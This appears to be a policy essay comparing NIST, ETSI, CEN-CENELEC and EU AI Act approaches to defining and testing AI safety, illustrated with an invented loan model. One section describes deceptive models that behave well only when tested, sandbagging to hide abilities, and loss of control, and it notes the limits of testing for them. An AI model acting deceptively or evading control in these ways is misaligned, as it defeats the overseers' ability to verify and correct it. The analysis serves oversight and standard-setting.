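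The article doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but under prEN 18228 the provider does. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the bank sets the level itself, as it does under NIST's framework.

The European approach is still stricter about whose losses count. The draft "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", so the bank can't rate a wrongful refusal as minor just because the bank itself loses only a little interest. A regulator can also reject the bank's criteria, and the bank can't use good results to argue that its model isn't high-risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), legislators assessed risk in the abstract when they set the categories, and left part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers.

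The bank has to judge the overall residual risk as well as each risk separately. Suppose it accepts ten unrelated faults, each of which wrongly refuses one good applicant in 200. Each looks tolerable, but together they refuse about one good applicant in 20 (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

The draft includes a hierarchy of risk control. In product safety, this normally means removing a hazard by design before adding safeguards, and relying on warnings only as a last resort. If postcodes lead the loan model to discriminate, the bank should try to remove them from the model before it resorts to warning loan officers.

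Fundamental rights are the hardest part of "safe" to turn into a requirement. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, found that nobody had ever used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a Joint Research Centre analysis that predicts new difficulties for the bodies that assess conformity. These difficulties arise because there is no agreed scale for rating the severity of discrimination, whereas an engineer can estimate how often a brake will fail and how badly people will be hurt.

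CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so a provider can conform without following it. According to ETUC, the draft also explicitly covers the needs of vulnerable people.

The draft isn't ready to use. It went to public enquiry in May 2026, and its only normative reference, prEN 18229-1, is part of the unfinished standard on trustworthiness.

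### One risk under three documents

Suppose someone could tamper with the repayment records that train the loan model, so that it refuses good applicants from one immigrant neighbourhood. The bank estimates a 2% chance of this each year, and expects 500 wrongful refusals before anyone notices. Each refusal costs the bank $400 in lost interest and costs the applicant $6,000, through dearer credit or a job she can't reach without a car. For $50,000 a year, staff could compare samples of the records with the original paperwork, which would almost eliminate the risk. (All the figures are invented.)

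The bank's expected loss is 0.02 × 500 × $400, or $4,000 a year. The applicants' expected loss is 0.02 × 500 × $6,000, or $60,000.

| Document | Who sets the limit | Whose losses count | Can the bank skip the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | The organisation | The bank's and other people's, weighed as the bank sees fit | Yes, if it considers an average of ten wrongful refusals a year tolerable and records this |
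| EN 304 223 | The operator | Left to the operator | Probably, because the check costs far more than the bank stands to lose |
| Article 9 and prEN 18228 | The provider, under a legal duty that regulators enforce | Those of the people affected, including their fundamental rights | Hardly, because the check is feasible and the harm includes discrimination |

EN 304 223 requires the bank to have tools to track and authenticate its data, whatever its risk tolerance. That tolerance matters for controls the standard doesn't name, such as this one.

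It is less clear how far cost counts under Article 9. Read literally, "as far as technically feasible" might require the bank to spend $5 million to prevent one wrongful refusal. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to a rule from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a company normally keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

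This seems the better reading, because under the literal one a provider could never know that it had done enough. The bank would still have to run the check, which costs $50,000 and prevents $60,000 of harm even before counting discrimination, but it wouldn't have to spend the $5 million. However, the reading comes from a scholarly article, and a regulator may not agree with it.

### How NIST tests the most capable models

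People who work on the most capable models, often called frontier models, tend to use "safe" in another sense. They want to know whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid or make a chemical weapon, or whether people could lose control of it. Average error rates don't help much here, because a single case could be catastrophic.

NIST does this work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). In early May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The agreements let government staff test the models for national security risks, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The trade publication CIO Dive reported that NIST later took the announcement down without explanation.

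Some of the centre's work is public, including DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published in October 2026 through its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem should help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST also launched a platform in July that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data can make a score more trustworthy, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

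A benchmark generally shows what a model can do by itself. A model might answer every chemistry question correctly and still be of little help to an amateur who can't handle the equipment. Researchers therefore measure "uplift", which is how much a model helps someone do harm. The centre released NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

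In a typical uplift study, one group gets the model and the internet, while another gets only the internet. Both attempt the same task, usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. Suppose 12 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it (again, the figures are invented). The uplift is eight percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18, so the model may not have helped. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 5 to 11, but few laboratories can recruit 2,000 people for a chemistry exercise.

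The comparison group matters as much as the numbers. If 18 in 100 people already succeed with an older model, the new one adds only two points. Developers would prefer that baseline, but if they all use it, each release can look harmless while the overall success rate keeps rising, from 12 to 18 to 20 in 100. A report on uplift should give both comparisons.

A well-run study can measure uplift, which an operational definition of "safe" requires, but somebody also has to decide how much uplift is too much. An uplift of eight points might be acceptable for picking locks and intolerable for nerve agents.

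### A threshold that the public can't read

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ordered officials to set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities in AI models. It provides for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

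NIST has a small role in this. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the process in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director. The NSA's director then decides which models are covered and must consult several named officials, but NIST's director isn't one of them. CIO Dive, however, listed NIST among the agencies that would define which models are powerful enough to review.

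A covered model isn't necessarily unsafe, and the order doesn't stop anyone from releasing it. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall below it.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it included.

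The government has reasonable grounds for keeping its hacking tests secret. A published list would show attackers what the government considers possible, and developers could train their models to score just under the limit. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

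The proposal for outside assessors is good because staff at these centres could check the benchmark without making it public. It may also become more important with time. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU has set a public threshold in the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to verify but is a weak guide to what the model can do. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce severe risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 and endorsed by the European Commission, sets out one way to do so.

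The code's chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, the developer defines levels of risk, decides which levels it will accept, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests miss something. It reports the results to the Commission and must usually also bring in independent evaluators, whereas EN 304 223 only recommends them for security testing.

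The developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk, much as the bank does under prEN 18228. But the developer can't leave out any of the four risks, whereas an organisation using the AI RMF decides for itself which risks to map.

### Loss of control and deception

Safety researchers call a model deceptive if it systematically misleads the people who test or use it. It might behave well only when it detects a test, or deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop a system. The table shows how close each document comes to addressing deception and loss of control.

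| Document | Nearest content |
|---|---|
| AI RMF | The ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its intended function |
| EN 304 223 | Recommendations on human oversight, on checking logs for unexpected behaviour and on monitoring a model's internal states |
| prEN 18228 | A general duty to identify hazards; no clause or annex has either subject in its title |
| June 2026 order | Cyber capabilities only |
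| NIST's uplift draft | How far models help people, which is a different question from what a model does against their wishes |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control as a named risk, and a duty to guard against deception during evaluations |

Only the EU code names both loss of control and help with chemical and biological weapons. NIST's Generative AI Profile includes weapons help among its 12 risks, but not loss of control.

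EN 304 223 is a security standard, but one of its recommendations could also help with safety. Monitoring a model's internal states could in principle reveal that it was working towards something other than its stated task. But ETSI recommends this only where it could help with security threats, and its examples of what causes unexpected behaviour are drifting data and poisoned data. An operator who followed the standard would look for an attacker or a change in the data, and might not consider that the model itself was the problem.

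This omission hardly matters for the loan model, because a scoring formula can't detect that it is being tested, but it is serious if the bank gives an AI agent access to customer accounts. The agent's underlying model may come from a developer that follows the code, but none of the standards the bank would apply to its own system calls for testing for deception.

### Whether standards can cover risks that nobody can yet measure

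Critics can argue that this gap is built into standardisation, because committees write down what engineers already agree on. For example, prEN 18228 explicitly defines the "state of the art" by what is generally accepted as good practice, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". Research on deceptive models is largely at that stage. The ISO/IEC drafting rules have a similar effect because they allow only requirements that someone can verify.

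Deception is especially hard to cover with a standard, because testing relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use. If the bank's agent handles 1,000 test accounts correctly, it may be trustworthy or it may have recognised the test, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't show which.

The reply is that knowledge becomes settled partly through people trying out provisional guidance. A NIST report on how to judge AI standards lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards. In early 2026 the centre sought comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Its uplift draft came out later that year. EN 304 223 shows that this route can work, since it began as government guidelines in 2023 and was a European Standard by the end of 2025.

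The reply is convincing for dangerous abilities, because researchers can already run uplift studies and hacking tests and mostly need to agree on baselines, sample sizes and reporting. It is much weaker for deception, which is not the subject of either NIST draft. Turning guidance into a standard also depends on publishing the tests. If the best hacking tests stay classified, a standards committee can't build on them, and outside researchers can't find their faults.

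Standards bodies can limit the damage a deceptive model could do even without a test for deception. EN 304 223 already requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which helps whether the system is deceptive or mistaken. A standard could also require an operator to cut off a running agent's access within ten seconds in each of 100 unannounced trials. The operator should run the trials on the system that grants the access, so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

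## Who writes the definitions, and by what right

The bank's loan model passed the robustness test when judged by its average drop in accuracy and failed when judged by its largest. A standard could settle which result counts with one sentence, such as this invented one: "The provider shall use the largest drop measured in any tested condition." A supplier could lose a sale because of that sentence, so several people would have an interest in keeping it out. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on which body writes the standard.

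### One sentence on its way through JTC 21

The sentence would enter JTC 21 through a working group, which does the drafting. Only individual experts appointed by national members or observer organisations can join these groups (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Those appointed by a national member serve in a personal capacity and don't speak for their country. The group doesn't vote. Its convenor judges whether the experts agree, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*.

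CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A persistent objector can therefore delay a definition for months if the convenor considers the objector's side important enough.

The full committee consists of national delegations of up to three people, who must present a national view that accounts for all affected interests. The chair seeks unanimity first, then consensus, and takes a majority vote only if both fail.

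| Step | Who takes part | Who decides | Who can read the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | Appointed experts | The convenor judges consensus | Participants |
| Committee | National delegations, plus observers without a vote, such as the Commission | Consensus, or a majority of national members | Participants and observers |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment | National members vote | The public, through national bodies |
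| Formal vote | National members, by correspondence | National members, by weighted vote | National members and their committees |
| Citation | Commission officials | The Commission | Anyone, once the Commission has cited the standard |

For the formal vote, CEN requires 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Abstentions don't count. Because the Commission requested the AI standards, votes on them are counted twice, once for all members and once for only those from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced this arrangement for decisions from 10 July 2023. A draft that passes the EEA count is approved even if it fails the full count, so the British and Turkish bodies can't block a standard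 that the EEA countries want.

A few large countries can block a draft together. Germany, France and Italy have about 46% of the EEA's population, so if their three national bodies voted against the draft, it would fail CEN's smaller count even if every other country approved. Germany's vote is weighted by its population of 83 million, but a few dozen committee members work out its position among themselves.

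Most of this work happens in private. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national body for details. The Commission sees much more than the public because it has permanent access to CENELEC's drafts, according to CENELEC (2025).

### The same sentence at ETSI and NIST

ETSI is based on direct participation by industry, according to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*, so the bank could send its own engineer to propose or oppose the sentence. National bodies would vote on the text only if it were to become a European Standard, and people outside ETSI could comment through them at that stage. The finished text is free to download.

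NIST has no committee to join, and anyone can comment on a draft, including someone denied a loan by an AI model. NIST staff could adopt a proposed sentence because of one good comment, or leave it out even if every commenter wanted it.

### Who the experts work for

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the best-known attempt to count them. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others from posts and conference profiles, and found 143.

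| Employer | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

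The list is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at over 300. If there were 300, the search missed 157 of them, and the true share working for corporations and consultancies could be anything from 26%, if none of the missing experts did, to 78%, if they all did. The search probably overstates at least the share of consultants, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee and a civil servant can't. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to assume a bias in who mentions the committee online.

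A survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness suggests the opposite. The questionnaire went out in March 2025, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the results. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

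Both counts could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. Without the 24 consultants, the business share in Corporate Europe Observatory's list falls from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gives no response rate.

The figures for national committees are more reliable because a few national bodies publish their members. They arguably also matter more, since national bodies have the votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society held 4% of the seats on the French committee and 2 of the 89 on the British one.

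Head counts also don't show how active people are. An officer of one national committee told the organisation that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to say much the same thing, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Both sources are anonymous, but the rules do allow a company with offices in seven countries to join seven national bodies.

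Businesses complain about the imbalance too. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, lists unequal influence in the committees among the main problems. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association, so he is unlikely to be hostile to industry.

Some evidence goes against the picture of corporate control. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation. On average, the consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC gets €366,000, for work on all subjects, not only AI. The four organisations have no vote, but a representative of one of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

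Large companies have also lost at least one important argument. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a "big push" from them to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 was also the editor of JTC 21's project on quality management. The companies' numbers helped them delay the decision by more than a year, but Europe still ended up with a separate standard.

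### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish who employs the experts, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect its reviews of the drafts. The Commission had earlier written that it "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. She found this position hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

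In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission said that this quotation left out its power to refuse a finished standard. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. But the Commission could not say whom the experts worked for. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each of them.

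The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would shut out every company that sells AI. This is a good argument against that rule, but not against publishing employers and clients, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

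Corporate Europe Observatory overstated how much secrecy the code of conduct requires. It quoted the code as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. According to the fuller wording that the Commission supplied, this applies when participants use information that isn't in the official minutes, unless the people concerned consent. At least one participant evidently read the code more broadly, and told the organisation that he or she couldn't even discuss who was on the committee.

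Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made non-binding suggestions for how to do so.

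The decision clears the Commission, but it doesn't settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Ombudsman has no authority over them.

### Skipping the final vote

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC shortened the process. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a delayed standard if the public enquiry vote was positive.

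Normally the committee revises a draft after the enquiry, and members then vote on the revised text. Under the shortcut, the committee leaves the comments for the next edition. Suppose a draft lets providers use the average drop in accuracy, and 40 people ask for the largest drop instead. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition keeps the average, and the bank's model passes until a second edition appears.

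Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. The drafts in question covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which agreement had been especially hard to reach.

CEN-CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said the drafting group would consist of already active experts, the working groups would see each draft for final comments, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. They had also consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses.

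The defence justifies the drafting group better than it justifies dropping the second vote. Most standards have only a few authors anyway, although choosing those who are "already active" favours employers who can pay for the time. The second vote gives members a chance to reject a text that ignored their comments. The boards wanted the standards by the end of 2026, but by October only EN 18286 had been published, and it had gone through both votes.

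### Whether private bodies may settle questions of rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which are private and have little experience with fundamental rights. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) similarly argues that these bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret such rights.

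Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the objection. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone fill that damaged a building, and the case turned on a harmonised standard. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private organisation had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It also said that the Commission subjected the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

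Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which national bodies sell, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. Anyone should therefore be able to request a free copy of EN 18286 from the Commission.

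Corporate Europe Observatory went further, arguing that if standards are law, the process of writing them should be as open as lawmaking. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court hadn't taken a position on those documents.

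The Commission may be right about the judgment, but it is odd that people gain a right to the text only when they can no longer easily change it. Parliaments debate bills in public, even though bills aren't law yet either.

### What can be said for the committees

The usual argument for leaving this work to standards bodies is that legislators don't know enough to write test methods. Even some critics accept this. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details to standards has some advantage because the law would otherwise be even more complex. But she said decisions about fundamental rights can't go to private organisations.

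Her distinction seems right. An engineer knows better than a member of parliament how to measure wrongful refusals among seasonal workers, but has no special knowledge of how many a society should tolerate. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because a sentence about average and largest drops looks like a matter of measurement but also determines whether a lender may serve one group badly as long as it serves the others well.

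Defenders of the system also note that the Commission checks every standard before citing it. Under its fairly demanding checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Its own staff review the AI standards. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but using the firm here would have been awkward because it has people in JTC 21.

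However, the Commission can only compare a standard with the law, and the law's term is "appropriate". A clause that uses the largest drop and one that uses the average drop could both be clear, testable and compatible with the AI Act. The Commission says it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. The check can stop a standard that contradicts the Act, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, but the committee chooses among standards that don't.

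The AI Act has so far given little support to the last defence, that committees can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a statute. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the legislators adopted it 38 months later, in June 2024. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the first citation took effect almost 41 months later. Parliament and the Council needed less than a year to pass the amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. Revisions may be faster than first editions, but JTC 21 has yet to show this.

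The critics' case also has a weakness, because the committee often leaves to others the question of rights that they tend to assume it settles. The draft standard on risk management leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, so taking the work away from JTC 21 wouldn't by itself give the decision to an elected body. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) comes closer to a remedy by proposing that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check new product laws to ensure they don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Legislators could then set a few limits themselves, such as the largest tolerable gap in wrongful refusals between groups of borrowers, and leave the committees to work out how to measure the gap.

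### NIST's way of doing it

NIST avoids some of these problems. Its drafts and final texts are free. Commenting takes time, but it is also free and doesn't require joining a national body or traveling to a meeting. NIST holds no votes, so a company with offices in seven countries can't use them to get extra ones.

In JTC 21, a consumer group can stop a bad definition if it persuades enough national bodies, but at NIST it can only comment and hope to persuade the staff, who take their instructions from the government of the day. Large companies also have an advantage in an open comment period because they can pay people to read a long draft line by line.

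NIST's approach is easier to justify because its guidance is voluntary and carries no presumption of conformity. If the European Commission published drafts, read the comments and gave the result legal force, critics would probably object that officials were making law without a vote. The EU could still make its standards free and its drafts public, as NIST does, while keeping its votes. The main obstacle is that national standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards.

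### How an outsider can change a definition

The best time to influence a European definition is before there is a draft. A company or charity can pay to join its national standards body, ask for a place on the committee that follows JTC 21, and seek appointment to a working group. It should start early, since one expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months.

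It should also bring its own wording. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in this work, said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies then submit their internal policies, and the rest of the group ends up editing them.

People without the money or time to take part directly can work through one of the EU-funded organisations. ANEC, for example, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Records of how a credit model treated seasonal workers would be useful to them.

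The next opportunity is the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) points out that anyone in a member country with a stake in the standard can comment, even without belonging to the national body. The enquiry on EN 18286 lasted 12 weeks. A useful comment names the clause, proposes new text and gives a reason. "Replace 'average' with 'largest', because an average of 4.3 points can hide a drop of 6" is much more useful to the committee than a letter saying that the standard is too weak.

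If CEN and CENELEC intend to skip the formal vote, a comment alone won't change the first edition, and the commenter has to persuade national bodies to vote against the draft. These bodies can only approve, reject or abstain, so they can't approve the draft on condition that the sentence is changed. Starting with the large countries makes sense because of the population rule.

Anyone who wants to comment on a NIST draft only needs to watch the deadlines. For example, the drafts on attacks and on uplift were open for comment in early December 2026.

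Once the Commission has cited a standard, the only remaining way to challenge it is a formal objection. Only a member state or the European Parliament can make one, and they have to argue that the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. An outsider would need to convince a ministry or a majority in Parliament, perhaps by arguing that a model can't have an "appropriate level" of robustness if it fails self-employed applicants whenever their numbers rise. A restriction could be enough, since the Commission could remove the presumption of conformity from the clause on averages and leave the rest of the standard in place.

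## When a government changes the vocabulary

An outsider who wants to change one word in a European standard has to persuade a committee, several national bodies or a ministry. A US president can change the words NIST uses much faster, because NIST is part of the executive branch. The Trump administration made or ordered four such changes between June 2025 and September 2026. Some could affect what the bank has to test, while others change little more than names.

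### "Safety" disappears from two names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The centre kept testing models for danger. The institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to evaluate their models before release, and the centre, its successor, made similar agreements with other developers in 2026. But Lutnick's department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A lending model that refuses too many women isn't that kind of risk, so the women it refuses can expect little help from the centre. They probably could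 have expected little from the institute either, since it also worked mainly on the most capable models.

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which it set up in 2024 to support the institute. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, but its priorities had changed about 14 months earlier. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

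### Three topics ordered out of the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI risk management framework. In August 2026, more than a year later, the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress, so version 1.0 was still current. The revision may have been published since.

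The instruction is harder to carry out than it looks because it isn't always clear which passages it covers. Govern 3 is an obvious target, since it gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. But the executive summary also mentions risks to "the environment, and the planet" and says that responsible AI should be "equitable and accountable". An editor could leave these phrases alone or treat them as indirect references to climate change and equity.

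The same choice arises for the tests. If NIST changed only Govern 3, the bank would still compare approvals between groups under Measure 2.11. If NIST also deleted Measure 2.11, a supplier could follow the entire framework without making that comparison. US law would still forbid discrimination in lending, but a lender buying the model could no longer ask for the results by citing Measure 2.11.

NIST probably can't drop fairness altogether. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which commissioned the framework, lists fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness that NIST has to define. NIST could define them narrowly, but only Congress can remove them.

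The administration justified the change by saying that AI should reflect objective truth and not what it called social engineering. This argument has some force for misinformation, because a government agency that helps decide what counts as false invites accusations of censorship. It is much weaker for lending, where people can compare approval rates without settling a political argument.

### What the September 2026 order covers

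On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). As far as the law permits, federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless somebody amends them separately. Historical records also stay as they are, according to *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (webindia123, 2026).

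For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" has had since the 2020 Act: roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by humans. A bank's loan formula that multiplies three numbers and adds the results arguably fits that definition, so it would be a "super intelligence" in a new federal document.

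The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new statutory definition. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Any proposal would have no legal effect until Congress passed it.

Wiley expects the proposal to affect several statutes, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress kept the current definition under the new name, nothing would change for the bank. If Congress limited the new term to systems that outperform people and replaced the old term with it in those statutes, NIST might no longer have a mandate to write guidance for loan models.

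Agencies have adopted "super intelligence" unevenly. NIST retitled its main page on AI within a day. The page dates from 2017, so a correct citation now pairs the new title with that date, which suggests that NIST has been working on super intelligence since then. At the end of September, the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old wording in legal language. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

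By October, NIST's centre had changed its name a second time, and its acronym was now CAISSI. Anyone naming it in a contract should copy the full name from NIST's website on the day of signing and add "or its successor".

### The reasons for the new term, and the objection to it

The order's stated reason is that current systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, so a term about 70 years old no longer describes them. (The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.) Trump had also told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

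*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The poll had no option to keep the old term. NIST's consultation on the AI RMF was longer. NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

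Critics object that the new term was already in use. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) points out that it described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Legislators were also using it in roughly this sense. Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a bill to ban superintelligence, by which its sponsors meant one type of AI. A reader who applied the order's definition to that bill would think it banned credit scores.

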